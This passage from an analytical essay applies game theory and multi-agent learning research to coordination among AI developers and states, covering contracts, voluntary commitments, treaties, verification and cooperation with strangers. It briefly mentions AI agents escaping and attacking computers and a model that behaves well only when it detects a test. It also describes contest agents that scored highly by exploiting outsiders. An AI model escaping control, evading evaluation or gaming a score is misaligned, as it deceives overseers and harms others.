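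Letting only one player pay the other is therefore not enough to produce the best outcome. Even when both can pay, promises of payment can fail if each player makes them independently. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that such promises don't achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later work has focused on payments that build up in small steps and on contracts that every player must accept.

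Yang and colleagues' method also makes some generous assumptions. Recipients can't refuse a payment, even one meant to exploit them. The payment isn't deducted from the reward that trains the payer's own behaviour, and counts against the payer only when it decides how much to give. The payer also needs to know how the others learn, although a version that estimated this from their behaviour also solved Escape Room, but more slowly. A company can't test thousands of payments to learn how a rival responds to money, though it can guess.

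### Mediators

All these methods require something that players can transfer to each other. A *mediator* removes this requirement by acting on the players' behalf. The players know in advance what the mediator will do, and each decides whether to delegate its move.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does. If the other player delegates, a player gets −1 by delegating too and −2 by defecting alone. If the other player defects alone, a player gets −2 either by delegating or by defecting alone, because the mediator also defects. Delegating is never worse than acting alone, so self-interested players can delegate safely without transferring any reward.

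*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) applies this idea to games played over many steps. The mediator is a learning agent. Every k steps, each player decides whether to commit to the mediator for the next k steps or play independently. The mediator's reward is the total reward of the players that have committed, so it is rewarded for helping them work together but not directly penalized for harming anyone else. A mediator that coordinated all the American AI developers and none of the Chinese ones could make the American group more careful internally or better at racing.

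### Contracts among language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with other mechanisms, using six language models from 2024 and 2025. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public-goods game and two others, all with a single round of moves. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, every model in a game wrote a proposal, and the models voted on which to use. They could still refuse the winning contract or decline to delegate to the mediator.

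The scores below run from 0%, the payoff if everyone defects, to 100%, the payoff if everyone cooperates. The second column shows the scores after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, with a longer record of past partners** | 23% | Not measured |
| **Reputation, with a simple record** | 32% | Not measured |
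| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediators** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

Selection removed the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but with contracts, mediators or repeated play it removed the models that couldn't use the mechanism well. This is good evidence that the mechanisms don't depend on players being kind. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest.

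These models had to write the contract terms themselves, unlike the agents in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. In a game where one player has to trust another to share the returns on an investment, most models' contracts did this only 50% to 67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, because the other players usually recognised it and voted for it. Mediators did worse than contracts in the mixed population mainly because two weaker models often failed to delegate to them.

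The gains from contracts were uneven. One version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". They also note that in their version of contracting, it is still an equilibrium for every player to refuse the contract and then defect, so the theory doesn't guarantee that models will avoid this outcome, though the ones tested mostly did.

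The games were also much simpler than Harvest or Cleanup, since each model made one move and the program enforced every contract perfectly. Tewolde and colleagues leave games played over time to future work.

### How much would a careless winner have to pay?

The race model of Han and colleagues shows how large a payment between two AI developers would need to be. In the earlier example with a 60% risk of disaster, a developer earns 1 if both are safe, 1.2 if only it is unsafe, 0 if only its rival is unsafe, and 0.6 if both are unsafe.

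The two developers could agree that an unsafe winner must give a safe loser part of the prize. If each trusts the other to be safe, the payment must be worth more than 0.2 on average, or a sixth of the prize. If each suspects that the other will cheat, it must be worth more than 0.6, or half the prize, because otherwise a developer that expects an unsafe rival does better to be unsafe too. The one-half threshold holds throughout the model's dilemma zone because an unsafe developer's expected payoff against an unsafe rival is half its expected payoff against a safe one.

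If the prize were worth $100 billion, the careless winner would owe more than $50 billion. A company might pay that in shares, but a state can't easily hand over half of a military advantage. The payment would also fall due just when the winner had become powerful enough to refuse. The developers could guard against refusal by each placing a deposit with a third party before the race, but each deposit would have to be about as large as the payment, and the third party would still need to find out who had cheated.

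## Commitments and agreements among developers and states

In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, the program collected every payment that a contract required. A court can enforce a legal contract between two companies, but no court can make the United States or China pay. Without automatic enforcement, the parties have to punish violations themselves or appoint someone else to do it.

### Punishing only those who break a promise

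Han and colleagues modelled both arrangements in their 2021 paper on voluntary commitments. Before the race starts, two developers can promise each other to work safely in every round. The promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that makes the promise and then works unsafely can be slowed down as a punishment, but nobody punishes a developer that never promised anything. The model has five kinds of developer:

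| | Promises? | Conduct if both promised | Conduct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punisher** | Yes | Safe, and slows down a partner that cheats | Unsafe |
| **Non-punisher** | Yes | Safe, and never punishes | Unsafe |
| **Cheat** | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| **Open risk-taker** | No | Does not arise | Unsafe |
| **Always safe** | No | Does not arise | Safe |

Punishers and non-punishers race if the other side won't promise, so an open risk-taker can't exploit them. As before, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn s(1 − p) each, where s is the speed of unsafe work and p is the probability of disaster. Ignoring the small cost of arranging the promise, a punisher earns 1 with another punisher and s(1 − p) with an open risk-taker. An open risk-taker earns s(1 − p) with either. Promising therefore has the advantage when

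1 > s(1 − p), so p > 1 − 1/s.

This is the lower boundary of the dilemma zone, which is 1/3 at s = 1.5. If the risk is only 0.2, two open risk-takers earn 1.2 each, which is more than two developers that keep a promise would earn, so few developers promise and there is nobody to punish. This avoids the over-regulation that punishing all unsafe work could cause at that risk. If the risk is 0.6, two open risk-takers earn only 0.6 each, and promises spread.

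Leaving developers a choice also has a practical advantage, because a regulator that wants to punish unsafe work only where it is harmful has to know the risk beforehand, and with a new technology it usually doesn't. In the model, developers learn which choice is more profitable by copying whoever earns more.

Promises don't remove the need for punishment, though. A developer that breaks its promise to a partner that never punishes gains as much as an unsafe developer gained against a safe one without promises, so cheating has the advantage up to the same level of risk, 0.78. As in the earlier model, this threshold falls to 0.60 if punishment slows both sides by 1. If punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by only 0.3, the punisher wins the race, and cheating no longer has the advantage at any level of risk.

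The simulations fit these calculations. When punishing took little from the punisher's payoff, adding promises got rid of over-regulation at low risk. When it took a lot, some cheats survived, but developers still did less unsafe work in much of the dilemma zone than with punishment alone. At risks of 0.75 and 0.9, most developers were safe with or without promises. Han and colleagues also tested an outside institution that punished cheats without reducing their partners' payoffs. The results were similar, although halving the penalty made the institution less effective in the dilemma zone.

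The model has only two developers in each race, and Han and colleagues leave larger groups to later work. With three developers, one refusal could lead the other two to race as well. The model also omits harm to the public, so two companies that both decline to promise may be doing what is best for themselves while endangering everyone else.

### A policy one company can rewrite

Anthropic's scaling policy is a unilateral promise. The company originally said it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

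There is a reasonable case for the change. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a close rival can't take many safety precautions without being overtaken. A promise that a company would probably drop under pressure gives its rivals little assurance, so it may be more honest not to make it.

But the new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, not on what its rivals are willing to do. If two companies are level and both adopt this policy, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if each would be willing to pause if the other did. In Han and colleagues' model, the same two companies could promise to stop together.

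Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken the new policy, since the company itself judges both its lead and its safeguards. Its embedded evaluators might disagree in public and its staff might resign, but neither could stop the company from changing the policy again.

Amodei has since argued that voluntary promises are not enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomes them but thinks one company breaking its promises is enough to put the public at risk. His own company's change of policy supports his argument.

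### The White House accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a joint commitment with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as it became known, has four parts, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into computer systems;
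2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The four parts deal almost entirely with procedures. The main exception is the promise that models won't gain access to systems in unintended ways, and an outsider could sometimes see a company break that promise. None of the four parts limits how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its models may become.

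The accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company's auditor could therefore approve controls that another's would reject. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may narrow the differences.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set the first dates. CNA (2026) reports these milestones from a White House statement:

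| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how the internal controls will be put in place |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| **31 January 2027** | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company is keeping its commitments, because anyone can check whether it has announced an auditor. But the companies have only four weeks to hire one, which favours firms they already work with. They have also promised only to "aim" for the board review. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge the quality of the minimum standards than to confirm that they exist.

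A company that breaks the accord faces no fine, but it would get bad publicity and might prompt legislation, since the signatories accept that it may make sense to write the commitments into law. American law also forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors, so a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might be held liable for the false claim, though not for the careless work.

### A request from the companies' staff

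The signatories of the employees' open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) want the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that slowing down is possible later. They don't ask for a slowdown now, and the letter doesn't bind anyone.

Senior signatories from rival companies include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

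In a Stag Hunt, common knowledge of this kind could matter a lot. A company that would slow down if others did is more likely to propose a slowdown after seeing that its rivals' chief scientists are worried too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma it would change little, because a company could share the worry and still do better by racing. The signatories signed in a personal capacity, and a chief scientist who wants to slow down may not be able to persuade the board.

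Schulman also hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 30 November are a start, although the companies wrote them separately.

### Amodei's proposed law

A law doesn't need every company's consent, so one company can't block it as a single player can block a formal contract. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom describe:

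- Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
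- The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain thresholds if safeguards hadn't kept up.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow. Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint the company would accept if the same rule bound its American rivals.

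A company loses much less ground by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. If every company has to wait 75 days, one that is three months ahead of its closest rival stays three months ahead. That makes the rule easier for the leader to accept, but it also lends some support to an objection Karpf (2026) raised in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Giving the government the power to block models answers part of this objection, as long as the companies don't write the thresholds.

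Mowshowitz supports most of the outline but doubts that its first two parts would have much effect. The leading companies already test their models, and he doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. Under Amodei's plan, companies would also remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. Liability can't deter a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, but it gives companies a reason to do more about smaller dangers than the rules require.

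Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In Gan's model, most of the extra risk came from competition for the prize. A ban would remove that prize only if it covered every serious competitor, and someone would still have to define superintelligence precisely enough to tell when a company had built it.

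### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people and allow further progress in stages. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further. OpenAI presents these limits as a way to keep people in control while AI continues to improve.

The most useful part of OpenAI's proposal is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. A company that can't show adequate safeguards would have to stop even if no one had caught it doing something wrong, so hiding information wouldn't help it. In Cleanup, by contrast, a contract has to detect what each agent did.

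The thresholds would need a measure that works across companies. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests, and considers it the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the n words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

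perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Raising that probability to 1/10 lowers the perplexity to 10, which is better.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to improve by accident, but it would make an awkward legal limit. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, which none of the models could have seen in training. The scores would also need adjusting because models split text into pieces differently. More importantly, further training or better tools can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became more dangerous.

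OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. It accepts that any standard will involve some judgement, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If companies each judged themselves, they would probably reach conclusions that suited them.

OpenAI also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer always knows whether its rival has promised and finds out after one round whether the rival is cheating.

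### The United States and China

When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the White House announced a continuing dialogue about advanced AI and a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other, but neither government accepted any limit on what it builds.

A hotline can still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, China might mistake this for a deliberate attack or sabotage, and an early call could prevent retaliation. A hotline may also make later agreements easier, since the United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles. But a government that kept an incident secret would face no agreed penalty, and the other side might never find out.

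According to ABC News, Amodei's September essay ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest.

The ranking fits the payoffs. Neither government gains much by letting terrorists use its models to make a pathogen, so neither has much temptation to defect from a ban on that. A speed limit would restrain what each side most wants to do. Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to fairly fast progress gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. This is true if both sides slow down, but a side gains the most if it keeps going while the other slows.

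### How far are these from a contract?

The table sets these arrangements beside a formal contract.

| | Who must accept | What counts as a breach | Who would detect it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal contract in a simulation** | Every player | Any action the rule penalises | The program | The agreed payment, every time |
| **Anthropic's policy** | Anthropic | Failing to pause when it has a significant lead and poor safeguards | Staff and embedded evaluators | Reputation |
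| **White House accord** | Each company that signs | Lacking the promised controls, team, auditor or committee | The company's own auditor | Reputation, and possibly lawsuits over false claims |
| ***Pacing the Frontier*** | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| **Amodei's proposed law** | Congress and the president | Skipping an assessment, a test or a wait, or passing a threshold without safeguards | Government, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government can block the model |
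| **OpenAI's proposed limits** | Developers or governments that adopt them | Passing a threshold without showing adequate safeguards | Undecided | Undecided |
| **US–China hotline** | Both governments | Hiding an incident | Spies, if anyone | No agreed penalty |

Of these, only Amodei's proposed law could force an unwilling company to stop, and Congress hasn't passed it. The president has also argued that strict rules could let China catch up. None of the arrangements moves money from a careless developer to a careful one, as a formal contract does.

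### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products and the companies might save a lot of money, so a court could see the agreement as a cartel.

Good intentions might not protect an agreement among AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and AI companies would have to make a similar argument.

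Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying its own model. Companies can also usually agree on how to test for a danger, as long as each still decides for itself what to build and when to release it. Agreeing to limit the pace of development carries much more antitrust risk.

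Governments can remove most of the antitrust difficulty. Companies that obey a law requiring a 60-day wait aren't making an agreement with each other, and American companies are allowed to lobby together for such a law. Congress could also exempt agreements to slow down from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence, though using it to slow AI would be new. Antitrust is therefore a bigger obstacle to private deals than to public ones, but these options offer little help to companies whose government doesn't want them to slow down.

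Competition law can also protect safety. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the rules required. If AI companies wrote a common safety standard and secretly agreed never to exceed it, regulators could stop them with a similar case.

### Can anyone check?

A limit on large training runs is the easiest kind to verify, because such runs need so many chips. Suppose an agreement bans runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. A chip of the type that Nvidia introduced in 2022 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice. With 100,000 of them, a run of that size takes

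10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. A secret data centre with a tenth as many chips would need eight years. Inspectors who kept track of where most of the world's advanced chips went would therefore have a good chance of noticing a violation.

But the limit would have to come down over time. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same result to a third every year, then after two years the secret data centre could match the banned model in less than eleven months. Newer chips would shorten the time further.

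A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes is much harder to check from outside, because a company can use a finished model for research on the same chips that serve its customers. Evaluators embedded in an American company could look at what the model was being used for, but no American evaluators have such access in China.

Past treaties show how much inspection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors who visit private factories. To protect trade secrets, a factory can cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go if it finds another way to show that it is following the rules. An AI company could likewise let inspectors confirm how it was using its chips without showing them its code.

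Inspections don't have to catch a cheat immediately. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula for a hidden lead, a cheat gains at most a month and a half if inspectors visit every three months and safe development runs at half speed. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead is right, the United States could discover Chinese cheating while still well ahead, but China would fall further behind if the United States cheated. China therefore has more reason to insist on frequent inspections, even though it may be more reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

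### Those who do not sign

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and an American law wouldn't apply to one working in China. If American companies waited 60 to 90 days with each new generation of models and lost that much progress each time, Chinese companies that didn't wait could close a lead of six to twelve months after two to six generations. The actual loss should be smaller, because American researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait.

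Amodei replies that the United States should use export controls to protect its lead and then use part of that lead to work on safety. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop Chinese users from accessing data centres in other countries over the internet, and guard against the theft and copying of models. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. If they are right, American companies can exercise some restraint without any agreement with China, at least for a while.

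A treaty can also give outsiders a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only once countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption had joined. No country therefore had to phase out the chemicals with only a few others. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out.

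Export controls don't give China a similar choice, because Amodei wants to keep them in place while the two countries negotiate. The United States could offer to relax them in return for verified limits, but the chips it sold would help China race if the agreement collapsed. It could reduce this danger by instead renting China computing power in data centres outside the country, but China might not want to depend on computing power that the United States could later cut off.

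### Could rivals pay each other to wait?

In Harvest, an agent that left the last apples alone could receive a payment from the others. AI companies could similarly pay a rival to delay a release. In the earlier example, a company with annual sales of $50 billion would lose $1.25 billion by releasing a model three months later. If four rivals thought the delay made them safer, they could cover that loss by paying about $313 million each. But each would prefer the other three to pay, and all four would already benefit from having one fewer competitor for three months.

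Such a payment would also look suspicious under antitrust law. Drug companies used to pay generic drug makers to delay entering the market, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that these deals can violate antitrust law. The government would probably have to approve any similar deal in AI, or collect the money itself through a levy on companies that go ahead.

No leading developer appears to pay a rival for being careful, but some have a stake in a rival's success. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents, though the figure may have changed since. If Google's only interest in an Anthropic victory were a 14% share of the prize, Google's enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model would fall from 1 to 0.86. If Anthropic led Google by 0.3, Anthropic could then maintain a safety level of 0.35 instead of 0.30. But Google keeps its shares however careful either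 company is, so the stake is more like a gift than a contract.

Han and colleagues compare their approach with the windfall clause, which would share the prize with society. They argue that the clause needs substantial new legal mechanisms, and they think ordinary contracts could enforce safety promises without them. Contracts may be enough for companies, if antitrust law allows them, but states would still need some other means of enforcement.

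States have paid their rivals for restraint before. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, and the United States bought the resulting reactor fuel over the next twenty years. Russia was paid as it delivered the fuel, so neither side had to risk the whole sum at once. A country that agreed not to train a model would have nothing similar to deliver. The other side would be paying on the basis of an inspector's report, and might have to keep paying for as long as it wanted the restraint to last.

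## Whether learned cooperation holds with new partners and single attempts

In most of these experiments, cooperation came only after long practice. The agents in Perolat and colleagues' orchard ran out of apples in every episode for several hundred episodes before they learned to use the time-out beam, and the program refilled the orchard each time. Two governments that signed an AI treaty would be trying it for the first time, each with a partner whose behaviour it couldn't be sure of.

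### What the resets teach

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, but expecting the game to end weakens that reason. Resets in Harvest instead let an agent fail again and adjust. They give it no reason to save apples for the next episode, because its reward stops counting when the current one ends.

An agent that learns from rewards needs those failures. Suppose a shortcut usually gains 1 point, but once in 1,000 times it loses 10,000. On average, each use loses about 9 points. An agent that has tried it 100 times still has a 90% chance of never having met the loss, in which case it has learned to favour the shortcut. After a million tries, it would have met the loss about 1,000 times and learned to avoid the shortcut. But if the first loss ends the game, the agents still playing have only ever gained points from the shortcut.

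Simulated agents get about a million tries. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained each agent for a billion steps, and an episode usually lasts 1,000 steps. A company that trained two major models a year would get 20 tries in a decade.

Agents also need practice with the mechanisms. Köster and colleagues' agents had to practise enforcing a taboo before others obeyed it, and Christoffersen and colleagues' agents had to try out random contracts before they could judge them. A new regulator and the companies it supervises would also learn through practice, but their early mistakes would have real consequences.

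Unlike these agents, people can reason about a disaster that hasn't happened, study other people's accidents, and become more cautious after a near miss. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when slow communication had added to the danger. OpenAI's pause in 2026 followed an attack by its own agents that did limited damage.

Near misses can replace resets if serious failures usually follow milder ones of the same kind. That may not hold for AI. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test gives little warning, and so does a rival developer that keeps its promises until it is far enough ahead to break them.

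### Playing with strangers

Melting Pot, the set of tests that Leibo and colleagues built, measures whether agents can cooperate with partners they have never met. It works as follows:

1. A group of agents, called the focal agents, trains in a game for as long as the researchers like.
2. The researchers separately train background agents to behave in particular ways. One kind in Cleanup cleans the river only if others are cleaning.
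3. In the test, both groups play the same game together. The focal agents know the map from training, but the background agents are strangers to them, and they can't learn any further.
4. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone, rescaled so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1.

In some tests, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers, while in others they are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' habits. Another kind of test fills every place with copies of a single agent, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved like that. An agent that always leaves the cleaning to others would do badly there, because nobody would clean.

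The researchers trained three learning algorithms on 21 games. In most games they also made a cooperative version of each algorithm by having its agents share rewards during training. On average, the cooperative agents did worse in the tests than the selfish ones. In a version of Stag Hunt, two of the three cooperative versions matched their selfish counterparts within their own group but scored closer to random play with strangers. They had met only cooperators in training, so they had never learned how to respond to a defector.

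Cleanup was an exception. Only the cooperative agents learned to do much better there than agents that moved at random.

In Harvest, the outcome depended on the map. On the open map, one type of cooperative agent collected an average of 65.7 apples in its own group, but only 24.5 and 13.4 in two tests with strangers. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since greedy strangers leave fewer apples for everyone. On a map with rooms that a single agent could defend, selfish agents of the same type collected 99.4 apples each in their own group, while cooperative ones collected only 26.1.

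The strangers usually earned more when they played with cooperative agents, but those agents often lost out by cooperating. A careful AI developer fears the same outcome if the rest of the industry is careless.

The tests covered only shared rewards, so they don't show how agents with guilt, envy or a concern for reputation would behave with new partners. For example, an envious agent with a fining beam should be harder to exploit than one that has only learned to share.

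According to Du and colleagues, an agent that meets strangers has to cooperate with those who cooperate in return and resist those who don't, and it can learn this only by training with partners who behave in many different ways. In one approach, the agent compares a stranger's actions with types of partner it already knows and picks a suitable response. AI developers have few types to compare, because only a handful of companies have ever been near the front of the race and no state has yet made and kept a binding agreement to limit its most capable models.

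### How a contest rewarded the wrong thing

A public contest in 2023 showed that agents can score highly with strangers without cooperating with them. Teams entered agents for four games, including Cleanup (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, *Melting Pot Contest*, 2024). In the final round, the organisers tested entries from 23 teams in 51 situations that the teams hadn't seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier agents, whose scores came from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a later edition of the tests.

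The winning entry followed rules that its designers wrote by hand, with no learning. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules. In Cleanup, the agents walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others in the line became full-time harvesters. In a game about claiming territory, the agents opened with a fixed series of moves and treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as an outsider.

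Agents that can recognise their own side can cooperate with each other in ways that disadvantage outsiders. In one match, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. In a Cleanup test, the background agent would clean if another agent started. The focal agents identified each other, cleaned enough to get it to start, and spent the rest of their time eating apples.

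These tactics worked because the score did not include the background agents' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, especially when the agents followed hand-written rules. The two best teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results by estimating how much cooperation each test required and how well each entry cooperated. The top entries tended to earn their points where cooperation wasn't needed, while some lower-ranked ones were better at cooperating. The organisers concluded that future contests should score each game separately and count the strangers' rewards too.

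A pact among AI developers could succeed in the same narrow way. If American companies coordinated closely and judged the pact only by their own safety and profits, they might consider it a success even if it convinced China that it had to catch up regardless of the consequences.

The next contest, in 2024, replaced the trained agents with language models that interacted in writing. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) scored them on how well they found opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners. The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

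### Agents that expect others to learn

The background agents in Melting Pot never change, but a real rival reacts to what others do. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents to make use of this. Their method, COALA-PG, works like this:

1. An ordinary learner plays a batch of games with a COALA-PG agent, adjusts its policy to earn more, and plays another batch.
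2. The COALA-PG agent remembers the earlier games, so it can see its partner changing.
3. Training rewards the COALA-PG agent for its total over the whole series. It can therefore give up some reward now if this teaches its partner a habit that pays off later.

In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. COALA-PG agents learned to exploit ordinary learners by steering them towards cooperation early in the series and taking advantage of that cooperation towards the end.

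Two such agents cooperated with each other. Each had learned to give the other a reason to cooperate, and neither could be exploited the way an ordinary learner could. They had to infer what kind of partner they faced from how it played.

COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate only if ordinary learners were also in the training group. When Meulemans and colleagues trained them solely with one another, the agents stayed in mutual defection. An agent that always defects can discover that its conduct affects others only if it trains with ordinary learners, because these learners change their behaviour during the series.

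The researchers also tried a simplified Cleanup with two players, who could temporarily freeze each other with a beam. COALA-PG agents got ordinary learners to do most of the cleaning and to fire less often. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by rival methods, because the river was cleaner and both players spent less time frozen. When two COALA-PG agents played together, they shared the cleaning more evenly.

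This is partly encouraging because the agents cared only about their own reward and needed no guilt or contract. A developer that thinks carefully about how its rivals will respond might also see that restraint can benefit it. But it might treat an equal fairly and leave a weaker competitor with most of the burden, as the agents in Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma rewarded ordinary learners for cooperating while defecting themselves. The method also depends on a long series of interactions with the same partner, so that early sacrifices can lead to later gains, and a developer close to the end of a race has little time left to influence what its rivals learn.

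### Language models at a shared lake

Language models are trained on text that includes a great deal about how people manage fisheries and what people think of cheats. Unlike the other agents, they can get the idea of restraint without first overfishing lakes many times.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether this knowledge is enough. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the copies choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and talk it over. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If the lake holds h tons and the group takes x, the stock doesn't shrink as long as

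2(h − x) ≥ h, so x ≤ h/2.

In a full lake, each player can sustainably take 10 tons. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tons double to 50, and another round of the same catches would empty the lake. Once the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river. The models had no training on the game and could not start over with a new lake, so each run was a single attempt.

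| | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 53% | 9.3 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 47% | 6.9 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 40% | 6.6 |
| **Qwen 110B** | 20% | 4.5 |
| **GPT-4** | 7% | 3.9 |
| **GPT-4o, with a greedy newcomer** | 33% | 6.6 |

Most of the fifteen models never kept the resource going for a full year, and several used it up in the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and they spent most of their conversation negotiating.

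The last row of the table comes from a test with an unfamiliar partner. Four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them. The fifth was told to maximise its own profit and didn't know what the others had agreed. The average total catch fell by almost half. In some runs, the four persuaded the newcomer to take less, so their norm could survive its arrival, but it survived less often than it did without a newcomer.

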